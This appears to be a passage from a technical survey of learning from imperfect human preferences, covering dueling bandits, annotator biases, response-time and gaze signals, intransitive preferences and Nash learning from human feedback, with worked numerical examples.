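These simulations were fairly easy in one respect. The best option was worth 50 and the option at the centre of the range was worth 0, so an error of 1 in the first round would hardly matter until the learner was near the peak. The estimates of growth also used only the last 1,000 rounds. The most important limitation is that no people took part. The simulated errors followed the assumed limit, so the results show how the algorithms behave if human error fades but don't test whether it does.

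### Does human error fade?

Cheng and colleagues write that people's feedback tends to improve as they interact with a system, and cite four works for this. By their own description, two of these assume that users learn what they like over time, so they aren't evidence that users do. The other two are behavioural. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007) is about how people balance exploring alternatives against sticking with what they know, as when choosing an ice cream or a partner. The other is an experiment on the same trade-off.

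Experiments of this kind have found that people try lesser-known options more often, and choose more variably, when they have more choices left to make. This would make early choices look less accurate than later ones, even though someone who orders an unfamiliar dish to find out what it is like has not misjudged anything. People's choices become steadier partly because exploring is less useful towards the end, so steadier choices don't prove that their perception has improved.

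The traveller learns the size of the room by staying in it, but an annotator who compares two answers about medicines usually never finds out what happened to someone who followed the advice. The participant in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* who lost trust in ChatGPT's policy advice lost it only because a colleague corrected the advice. Without such corrections, practice may make annotators faster or more consistent but not more accurate.

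Fatigue would have the opposite effect, and its impact in this model depends on how it changes people's choices. If tired people choose more randomly, their β falls. Halving β has the same effect as an error equal to half the true difference in utility, which may exceed the limit for clear pairs but can't reverse any majority. Fatigue does more harm if annotators begin to favour the first or the longer answer, because a constant bonus for one side can reverse close comparisons. RoSMID mostly selects close pairs late in a run, when it assumes the user is most accurate.

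When many people share the work, the round number *t* no longer measures each person's experience. Suppose 1,000 annotators make 100 comparisons each, and each one improves at ρ = 0.75. Their total error can reach about 41,500, compared with 7,500 for one person who makes all 100,000 comparisons. If the annotators work one after another, each newcomer starts with large errors, so the error in the learner's feedback never fades. The model therefore suits one person's long-term use of a recommender system or assistant better than a typical annotation project.

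### Users who learn only from what they try

In an earlier model, users improve with experience instead of time. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a user who doesn't know her own preferences in advance. She chooses one of two recommended items, finds out how much she likes it, and updates her estimates. The system sees only which item she chose.

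Her error about an item is at most of order t^γ/√n, where *n* is roughly the number of similar items she has already tried and γ, between 0 and 0.5, measures how poorly she learns. If she has tried all kinds of items equally, this limit falls like t^(γ−0.5), and γ + 0.5 corresponds to ρ. But her experience may be uneven. If γ is 0 and she has watched 9,990 comedies and 10 westerns, the limit is about 0.01 for another comedy but 0.32 for another western. Cheng and colleagues' limit for ρ = 0.5 would be 0.01 for both.

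A viewer's misjudgment can keep a recommender system from learning what she would like. If she underrates westerns, she turns them down when the system recommends them, so she never learns that she would like them. The system counts each refusal as further evidence that she dislikes westerns, so more rounds don't correct the mistake.

Yao and colleagues propose an algorithm called RAES that deliberately broadens the user's experience. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains all the preferences still consistent with her choices, and proceeds as follows:

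1. It finds the comparison that would best narrow down the ellipsoid.
2. It calculates whether the user knows enough about such items for her answer to be reliable. If so, it asks, and cuts away the part of the ellipsoid that her answer rules out.
3. If not, it shows her two items that combine something familiar with opposite amounts of the quality she knows least about. Whichever she picks, she gains experience of that quality.
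4. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops educating her and recommends the item that looks best, asking further questions only in the earlier phase.

For a user whose preferences are a weighted sum of *d* features, the regret of RAES is at most of order d² × T^(0.5+γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows with T at the same rate as RoSMID's when γ + 0.5 equals ρ. In simulations, RAES had lower regret than Doubler, Sparring and Yue and Joachims' method. Yue and Joachims' method did reasonably well with users who had broad experience from the start, but much worse with users who knew little about some kinds of items, because it doesn't make users try those items. Like that method, RoSMID moves step by step from a current option and doesn't make users try unfamiliar items, so it may have the same weakness.

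The same approach could be useful in annotation. For example, before relying on someone's comparisons of legal answers, a developer could show them a range of such answers and how each turned out. In a recommender system, a drawback of the approach is that some recommendations serve to inform the user and may not please her.

Learning from such users can also be slow. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a related model with a fixed list of options, where the user rejects options that are clearly worse and does not report her experiences. To find the best option with an error probability of at most δ, the system needs on the order of 1/δ interactions, and no method can do better. Reducing the risk of error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many interactions. If the system could see how much she enjoyed each option,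 the same reduction would take only about twice as many.

### What a learner's choices reveal

RAES can choose what to show the user. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can infer if it only watches. A person repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions and experiences the rewards, while the observer sees only the actions.

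Suppose first that the person's own regret is sublinear, so that they eventually choose well. The observer can then identify good actions by guessing that the person's latest action is their favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own regret.

The observer can't learn much else. If someone eats at the same noodle bar every day, they may like every restaurant in town equally or find all the others terrible. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, both explanations fit the behaviour, so no method can reliably estimate every option's reward, however much data it has.

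The observer can do better if the person never becomes fully decisive. In the second model, the person picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), and the estimates approach the true rewards. The observer counts how often the person picks each action and takes logarithms of the counts to estimate the differences in reward. If β is 1 and someone ends up watching thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and westerns 9%, the reward for thrillers is about 1 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is about 1 higher than for westerns. The early, badly informed choices distort these counts, but they matter less as later choices accumulate. If the person's total error grows no faster than √T, neither does the observer's, ignoring logarithmic factors.

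Like Cheng and colleagues' model, the second result assumes that the person's estimates improve, but it limits only their total error, so the estimates can occasionally get worse. It also requires the observer to know β. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how rarely the person picks their least popular action, because two or three picks give little information about an action's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also predict the person's eventual choice probabilities with a total error of order √T, but they have not proved it.

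A dueling bandit avoids part of this difficulty because it can ask the noodle bar regular to choose between two other restaurants. That comparison gives information about restaurants the regular would never pick from the full list, though these are also the ones the regular has had the least chance to learn about.

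## Biases that persist and the extra information that can expose them

Experience corrects some misjudgements, but a judge who never finds out how her choices turned out may keep the same bias indefinitely. More comparisons of the same kind won't expose this bias, so a learner needs other information, such as choices by judges with different biases, reactions to a deliberate change, the time each choice took, or answers to a different question. Using any of this information requires assumptions that the choices themselves can't confirm.

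### A constant bonus for one option

Suppose a judge compares three wines whose true values are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and always overrates A by 2 because she likes the producer. At β = 1, she picks A over B 73% of the time, and all her choice probabilities match those of an unbiased judge who values the wines at 3, 2 and 0. Like the shared bonus for long answers, her bias becomes part of A's score, so neither Xing's cycle test nor more comparisons can reveal it.

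A dueling bandit that relies on the biased judge settles on A and adds 0.46 to its regret in every later round, as can happen at ρ = 1 in Cheng and colleagues' model. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) describes the same problem for ratings that are biased against a group of options. Regret grows linearly if the best option belongs to that group and the top-rated option doesn't. A smaller bias can be harmless to a bandit. If the judge overrated A by only 0.5, B would still win most of its comparisons and the bandit would settle on B.

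### Judges with different biases

A second judge who gives A no bonus would pick it over B only 27% of the time. The log-odds for the two judges are 1 and −1, so their biases towards A differ by 2. But we can't tell from their choices alone whether the first judge overrates A by 2, the second underrates it by 2, or each is wrong by 1 in opposite directions. Averaging over many judges gives the right answer only if their biases cancel out.

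In *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025) describe each evaluator by one number, η, the probability that the evaluator's answer matches the true outcome of a comparison. Each evaluator therefore has their own flip rate, 1 − η, in the sense used in the section on reward models. An evaluator with η = 1/2 answers at random, and one with η = 0 always reports the opposite of the true outcome.

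If the learner knows every η, it can undo the flips. It subtracts 1 − η from each evaluator's reported share, multiplies the result by 2η − 1, adds up these products, and divides by the sum of (2η − 1)². Suppose option *i* truly beats *j* 80% of the time and two evaluators have η of 0.9 and 0.2, so they report wins for *i* in 74% and 32% of comparisons. The estimate is

[0.8 × (0.74 − 0.1) − 0.6 × (0.32 − 0.8)] / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.8

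The second evaluator is usually wrong but still helps. Tang and colleagues' algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, averages the results over each option's rivals, and shows the two options with the highest averages. It therefore looks for the Borda winner, the option with the best average chance of beating the others. The algorithm can't choose which member of the group makes the comparison.

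For a fixed group of evaluators, the average regret per round is provably at most of order √(log T / T) / Γ, where Γ is the average of (2η − 1)² over the evaluators. An evaluator with η = 0.1 contributes as much to Γ as one with η = 0.9 (0.64 each), while one with η = 0.6 contributes only 0.04. Feedback that consistently opposes the truth is therefore as useful as feedback that consistently matches it, provided the learner knows which is which.

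When the learner doesn't know the biases, it repeats two steps twice in every round. It estimates the winning probabilities with the η values fixed, then updates each η with those probabilities fixed, adding a penalty for moving far from the previous value. The regret bound has the same form as before, plus a term for the loss of reliability in the confidence margins from using estimated η values. The average regret is guaranteed to tend to zero only if this loss of reliability fades.

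In experiments, Tang and colleagues report up to 86.9% less regret than with other algorithms. The advantage was larger when evaluators were more biased and when the options were more alike.

The unknown-bias version has to start from a reasonable guess about who is reliable because, as with a separate β for each annotator, the answers alone can't show which of two opposed groups is right. A single η per evaluator also can't describe the wine judge, who reverses the true odds between A and B (η = 0) but judges B against C correctly (η = 1). The method therefore suits evaluators who are careless or contrary in every comparison much better than those who favour a particular option.

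### Many sources with a limited total error

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), M sources, which may be people, AI judges or simple rules, compare an agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy in each round. Each source's choice probabilities can differ from those of an ideal judge in any way, as long as the differences add up to at most ω over T rounds.

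If the agent already knows how its environment works, regret is at most of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. While ω is small, more sources reduce regret by averaging out random slips. Once ω exceeds about √(T/M), the sources' errors dominate, and in the worst case additional sources don't help. If the agent also has to learn how its environment works, the bound has another term that more sources never reduce, because they all judge the same behaviour.

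A small average error is enough to change from one regime to the other. With a million rounds and one source, the change occurs at ω = 1,000, when the source's choice probabilities are off by an average of 0.1 percentage points. With 100 sources, it occurs at an average of 0.01 points. By comparison, the wine judge is off by 46 points whenever she compares A with B.

Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the ω term. Suppose the better of two actions beats the reference 51% of the time and the other 50%, but every source answers at random. Over 10,000 rounds, each source's total error is at most 100. The learner can't tell the actions apart, so it can expect to choose the worse one about half the time and lose about 50. More sources would not help, because their answers would also be random.

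A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 10, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for Shi and colleagues' method, ignoring constants. Their method gives less weight to comparisons the learner is uncertain about, as Di and colleagues' method does to protect against flipped answers. It also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee fails if the true total is higher than this limit.

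Regret is sublinear only if ω grows more slowly than T, so the average error of each source must approach zero. This requirement rules out most persistent biases. Shi and colleagues count every difference from the ideal judge as error and leave sources whose preferences legitimately differ to future work.

### Changing what the judge sees

A learner can also test for a bias by deliberately changing one feature of a comparison and measuring how the judges' choices change. Suppose judges pick an answer 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which gives log-odds of about 1 and 0. The answer's real lead is then 0.5, and coming first adds 0.5 while coming second subtracts 0.5. This works because changing the order doesn't change the quality of either answer. Lengthening an answer to test for a length bias is less conclusive, since the extra text may make it better or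 worse.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a harder case, in which the bias affects what a person learns from experience. A user repeatedly picks one of several options, and each attempt succeeds or fails. The user keeps a belief about how often each option succeeds, draws a random guess from each belief, and tries the option with the highest guess. An AI system sees the choices but not the results.

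A fixed bias makes a user miss some successes or mistake some failures for successes. Such a user provably behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options have different success rates. For example, someone who overlooks half of all successes, with options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time, behaves like an attentive person whose options succeed 40% and 30% of the time. No analysis of their choices can tell the two users apart better than guessing. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, machine-learning classifiers were right 50% of the time.

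The bias in this example is fairly harmless because it leaves the options in the right order. But the argument applies equally to someone who overlooks successes at only one option, and that person may end up preferring a worse option.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. A user can then get stuck on an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users had 17 times as much regret as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

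To detect this bias, the system makes the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in it and leaves, while a biased user barely registers the failures and stays. In the main test, users began with estimates of 83% for one option and 33% and 38% for two others. An unbiased user who records 16 failures lowers the first estimate to 23%, below the other two.

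After 16 rounds, users' choices were enough to tell biased from unbiased users with about 95% accuracy, assuming both types are equally common. A gentler version, which interferes only when the user picks the option voluntarily, took 27 rounds but imposed an average of 9.6 failures on an unbiased user instead of 16.1. The theory guarantees success only after 260 rounds.

The simulated bias was extreme. With this test's settings, a biased user who is 83% confident recognises only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases were harder to detect, and some remained undetected after 600 rounds. A fixed bias can also stay completely hidden. A user who misses successes but always recognises failures judges a forced failure just as an unbiased user would. Forcing successes might expose this bias, but Biechy and colleagues don't test this approach.

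The method assumes that the observer knows the user's starting beliefs and how the user learns. A real person might stay with a failing option out of habit, or because they think the failures are a temporary fault, which would be correct in this experiment because the system is causing them. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice. They want a strict ban on inventing outcomes, and recommend low-stakes tests with consent and counter-evidence that the user can verify. They have not tried the method on people.

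### Why a fast choice suggests a strong preference

Response times are easier to collect. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology, relates them to preferences. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence about two options, *a* and *b*. The total starts at 0 and changes at an average rate *v*, the utility of *a* minus that of *b*. The person chooses *a* when the total reaches a threshold *h*, and *b* when it reaches −*h*. The more the utilities differ, the sooner the total reaches a threshold, on average.

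In this model, the probability of choosing *a* is σ(2hv), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the average time is (h/v) × tanh(hv). The table shows the results for h = 1, with time in the model's own units.

| Difference in utility | Share choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices hardly distinguish a difference of 2 from one of 4, because nearly everyone picks the better option in both cases, but the average decision time at 4 is half that at 2. When differences are small, choices change more with the size of the difference and times change less, so times add little information.

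*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied this idea to bandits. If a choice of *a* counts as 1 and a choice of *b* as −1, the average choice is tanh(hv). Dividing it by the average response time gives v/h, which ranks options correctly even if *h* is unknown. The algorithm calculates this ratio for each pair, fits a utility function to the ratios, and repeatedly drops the options that look worst until its time runs out. The method suits online shops well, because shoppers skip most products and their choices alone don't show how much they dislike each one.

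The researchers tested the algorithm on three datasets of human choices and response times. It picked the wrong option less often than the same algorithm using choices alone. Not knowing how much of each response time was spent reading made little difference. However, the researchers simulated each participant's answers from a drift-diffusion model fitted to that participant, so they were assuming the model was accurate. They also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention wanders.

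Later work, such as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025), applied response times to reward models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must infer a new person's values from a few labelled examples. The model can't do this for everyone from labels alone, but it can if it also has response times and people's thresholds are known.

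In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 2. The average preference favours B by 0.25, but at h = 1, A gets 52% of the votes. Those who prefer B decide in about half the time, which shows that their preference is stronger. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns one person's choice and response time into an unbiased estimate of that person's preference. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average of the estimates approaches the true average preference as more people answer, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

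In one test, 98 people chose between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. With 5,000 choices and the extra information, the estimated preferences pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone. This is modest support, because both estimates are close to the target and the target came from fitting choices.

The method depends on everyone having the same threshold *h*. Someone who answers quickly out of impatience would seem to have strong preferences, so their answers would count for more than a careful person's. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments. They also note that standard preference datasets don't record response times.

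### Leaning towards an option and overrating it

None of this separates a bias from a true preference. Response times can do so when a person leans towards an option before looking at the evidence, so that the total starts closer to one threshold, but not when the person misreads the evidence, which changes the speed *v*. The table compares three judges who all pick A 75% of the time, again with h = 1.

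| Judge | Average time when choosing A | Average time when choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A, though the options are equally good | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Overrates A by 0.55, though the options are equally good | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Correctly sees that A is better by 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The leaning judge picks A quickly and B slowly because she starts out closer to choosing A. Response times don't distinguish the other two judges. The wine judge overrates A, so her response times would match her mistaken preference. Methods that assume an unbiased starting point would also treat the leaning judge's fast choices as a sign of strong preference.

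Both types of bias occur in experiments. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found that time pressure strengthened people's usual tendency to act selfishly or generously, which suggests that they started closer to their usual choice. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, people looked for targets under instructions that made them more or less willing to report one. A bias in how they accumulated evidence explained the results better than a change of starting point. If annotators' biases also lie in how they accumulate evidence, recording response times won't reveal them.

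### Where people look

Eye-tracking can show what a judge never looked at. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people chose between two AI-generated images and tended to look longer and more often at the one they picked. Gaze predicted their choices with 68% accuracy. But the clearest shift towards the chosen image came only about a second before the answer, so asking people for their choice is simpler than inferring it from their gaze. The researchers consider it premature to train reward models on gaze alone. They suggest that when a person's gaze shows signs of low confidence, the label could be given less weight or sent for a second check.

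Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model with a map of the reader's attention, which is strongest where the reader is looking and fades around that point. The model predicted people's preferences more accurately than a baseline model. This doesn't show that the model detects their mistakes, because a model may predict biased choices better by learning the bias.

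Gaze seems more useful for finding the hidden differences that Xing describes. If an annotator never looked at the sentence about a dangerous drug interaction, their choice is no evidence about that sentence. But even if they read it carefully, their choice may not reflect the danger, because they may not know that the interaction is dangerous.

### Changing the question or training the annotator

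Developers can try to get people to choose the way the preference model assumes they do, rather than changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. They taught people how many points each object was worth, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked which they preferred.

People can judge such paths in at least two ways. Suppose one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, and another drives straight towards the destination but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. The first has more points so far, while the second made better decisions. A learner that assumes the wrong standard will misinterpret the choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one standard or the other in three ways:

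- **Showing the numbers.** They displayed each path's points or the quality of its decisions. Choices moved significantly towards whichever standard they displayed, but this requires knowing the true values in advance.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. This worked for both standards in the same game. In a new game it worked only for points, perhaps because judging the decisions was tiring, or because people already judged mostly by decisions.
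- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the tests compared individual labels, so the results may be less certain than the p-values indicate. Choices that fit the assumed model better didn't always improve learning. People trained to count points did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering values from that type of choice. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to focus people on results, but it significantly moved them towards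 judging decisions.

All of this assumes that people's values stay the same while the way they express them changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they don't try to alter the values. Their experiments can't show whether annotators' own values would stay the same, because the researchers supplied the values. An annotator who compares medical answers has her own view of how much a plain explanation matters. If a developer trains her to count factual errors, her choices will become more consistent and easier to predict, but her liking for plain explanations will disappear from the data, and the reward model will learn the developer's preference instead.

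No wording of the question is neutral, so the objection doesn't show that developers should leave the wording unchanged. Even people asked simply which path they preferred judged mostly by the quality of the decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to different questions and keeping them separate. A learner needs both kinds of answer, because choices about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while choices about decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Developers who train annotators could also show them the pairs they judged differently after training and ask which choice they stand by.

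## Preferences that form cycles

The remedies so far assume that a person has one fixed value for each option, even if it is hard to recover. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such values, however carefully they judge. Psychologists call these preferences intransitive. They seem uncommon in individuals, but a group can show the same pattern when its members are each consistent but disagree with one another. Some training methods now don't use fixed values.

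### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to create conditions in which people would reliably show cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, ranging in equal steps from *a*, a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, to *e*, an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so the difference between neighbouring gambles was clear in prize but hard to see in chance. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better chance when they compared *a* with *e*.

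Tversky screened 18 Harvard students in a short session and kept the eight who showed this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged every pair 20 times in all, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed at least one cycle, and he found the effect statistically significant for five.

One student preferred *a* to *b* 75% of the time, *b* to *c* 85%, *c* to *d* 80% and *d* to *e* 85%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those four results imply that the student would prefer *a* to *e* 99.7% of the time, but the student did so only 15% of the time.

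Another student explained that he picked the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. He did not think this could make his choices intransitive, but wasn't sure. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skills, and some again made cyclic choices without realising it. An annotator who judges answers by accuracy, but by style when two seem about equally accurate, follows the same kind of rule.

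### How common are real cycles?

Tversky wanted to know whether cycles could occur, and he selected both the gambles and the students to produce them. When he tried the gambles on 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion, but only six did when he made the gambles' chances of winning differ more.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that even the selected students had intransitive preferences, because a person's ranking may be consistent at every moment but change from day to day. In their example, a professor meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom. She teaches near the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over the term she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the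 time, although she always follows the same sensible rule.

A cycle is therefore convincing only if no mixture of rankings could produce it. If *x* is chosen over *y* with frequency *p*, and *y* over *z* with frequency *q*, any mixture of rankings implies that *x* is chosen over *z* with frequency at least *p* + *q* − 1. The student described above chose *a* over *d* 45% of the time and *d* over *e* 85% of the time, so a mixture of rankings would have *a* chosen over *e* at least 30% of the time. The student chose it 15% of the time. But with 20 choices per pair, violations like this could easily be due to chance (the p-value for all of this student's choices together is 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, and again found a significant violation for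 only one.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a model to data from Tversky's experiment and six later versions, including this one, and reached a different conclusion. In their model, people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in the chance of winning. About 30% of participants made intransitive choices that the model predicted, though a transitive model also fitted well in a third of these cases.

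However, *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* found that very few people violated transitivity systematically. Only one in 136 did so in both of two designs where a rule like Tversky's would predict violations.

Response times offer another way to separate cycles from noise. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) assume that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. They conclude that someone prefers *x* to *y* if, within every time limit, the person chose *x* at least as often as *y*, and more often for at least one limit. They applied this test to two existing experiments with gambles and looked for cycles in the sets of options where it identified a preference between every pair. Half of the participants had cycles in at least 19.7% of these sets in one experiment, and in at least 9.1% in the other.

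This is the best evidence that some cycles are more than noise. But a person who leans towards an option before looking at it also chooses it quickly, so a habit formed over many repetitions could look like a preference in this test. All of these later studies used gambles, and it is unclear how far their results apply to comparisons of chatbot answers.

### Consistent people who disagree

Three annotators rank three summaries of the same article.

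| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If a developer sends each comparison to a randomly chosen annotator, A will beat B, B will beat C and C will beat A in the dataset, each about 67% of the time. Asking the annotators again wouldn't reveal a problem, since all three would repeat their answers.

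Pooling individual rankings can produce only cycles of limited strength. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a three-way cycle, so the three winning shares add up to at most 200%, and at least one of them is 67% or less. The irregularity that Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes doesn't require a cycle of majorities.

### What a reward model does with a cycle

No set of scores can represent the annotators' majorities. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. As in Xing's example, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect:

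- If all three pairs are equally common, the summaries get equal scores, and optimisation leaves the policy where it started.
- If nobody compares C with A, the remaining data fit perfectly and A comes first.
- If nobody compares A with B, B comes first.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The model can learn a cycle, and with enough data, its prediction for A against B doesn't depend on how often people compared other pairs. But it doesn't identify a best answer, so the developer needs another definition of "best".

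### Three definitions of the best option

- A **Condorcet winner** beats every other option in a majority of direct comparisons.
- A **Borda winner** has the highest average chance of beating the others.
- A **von Neumann winner** is a lottery over the options that no option beats more than half the time.

The Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winners can differ even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average win rate is 67.5%, compared with 55% for A. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would also rank B first, because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each option's total number of wins. The von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so here it selects A.

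Now suppose each option beats the next 70% of the time. The table shows how often each row's option beats each column's option.

| | A | B | C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

There is no Condorcet winner, and all three options tie for Borda winner. The von Neumann winner is a lottery that gives each option an equal chance. Against A, for example, it wins (50 + 30 + 70)/3 = 50% of the time, and the same against B and C. Any other lottery loses to some option more than half the time. Always choosing A loses to C 70% of the time, and tossing a coin between A and B loses to A 60% of the time.

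In a three-option cycle, each option's probability in the lottery is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here all the margins are equal, so each option has a probability of one third. The 70% majorities are slightly too large to come only from pooling people whose own preferences have no cycles. If everyone answers according to fixed preferences, at least one person in ten must have cyclic preferences.

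### From dueling bandits to language models

Early dueling-bandit algorithms needed a consistent ranking, or at least a Condorcet winner, because they measured regret against a single best option. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues studied contextual dueling bandits, in which the learner sees some information, such as a search query, before it picks each pair. They proposed the von Neumann winner as a target, which is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against any single option. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a lottery always exists.

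Munos and colleagues applied the same definition of "best" to language models. The context is the prompt, and the lottery is the policy, since a language model already gives every possible answer a probability. In their game, two players each submit a policy, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. If both submit the von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching. This is called a Nash equilibrium, which is why the method is called Nash learning.

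Self-play preference optimisation, which followed in 2024, trains a model on comparisons among its own answers. One model can act as both players because they face the same problem.

### How Nash-MD works

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm is called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. Like ordinary RLHF, it uses a KL penalty with optimisation strength λ. After fitting the preference model, it repeats four steps:

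1. **Build an opponent.** It blends the current policy with the starting policy by multiplying (current probability)^(1 − η/λ) by (starting probability)^(η/λ) for each answer, then rescaling. Here η is a step size.
2. **Measure win rates.** It uses the preference model to calculate how often each answer would beat the opponent's answers.
3. **Update the policy.** It multiplies the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(η × win rate) and rescales. The result is the new current policy.
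4. **Reduce the step size.** It lowers η and starts again.

In one example of the 70% cycle, λ = 10 and the starting policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. In Munos and colleagues' schedule, η starts equal to λ, so the first opponent is the starting policy. A beats that policy 50% of the time, B 36% and C 64%. After the update, the policy gives A 65% of the time, B 2% and C 33%.

C gains most because it beats A, which is still the most common answer. As C becomes more common, B wins more often, because B beats C. The probabilities settle at about 58% for A, 8% for B and 34% for C. Without the penalty, they would settle at one third each. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would have left the policy at 80% for A, 10% for B and 10% for C.

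The blended opponent is meant to stabilise training. In a cycle, a policy that trains only against itself may keep circling the equilibrium, favouring C, then B, then A. Older methods deal with this by averaging all past policies, which takes too much memory for large language models. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most 8λ²/(T + 1) after T rounds. At λ = 10, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds, but in the example the divergence is about 0.03 after three rounds.

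A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical version samples one answer from the policy and one from the opponent. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that its answer wins.

### Comparisons with standard methods

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge which summaries were better. The table shows how often each version of their method beat a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

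| Opponent during training | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|
| The current policy only (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend with weight 0.125 on the starting policy | 59.8% |
| Blend with weight 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend with weight 0.75 | 28.4% |
| The starting policy only | 14.8% |

The version with weight 0.125 also won a majority against each of the other 12 models, so it was the Condorcet winner among the 14 tested. But the test compared one RLHF model with 12 variants of Nash learning, which gave the new approach more chances to do well. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, since the result also depends on how good the learned reward and preference models are. An AI model judged the summaries, so the test doesn't show which ones people would prefer.

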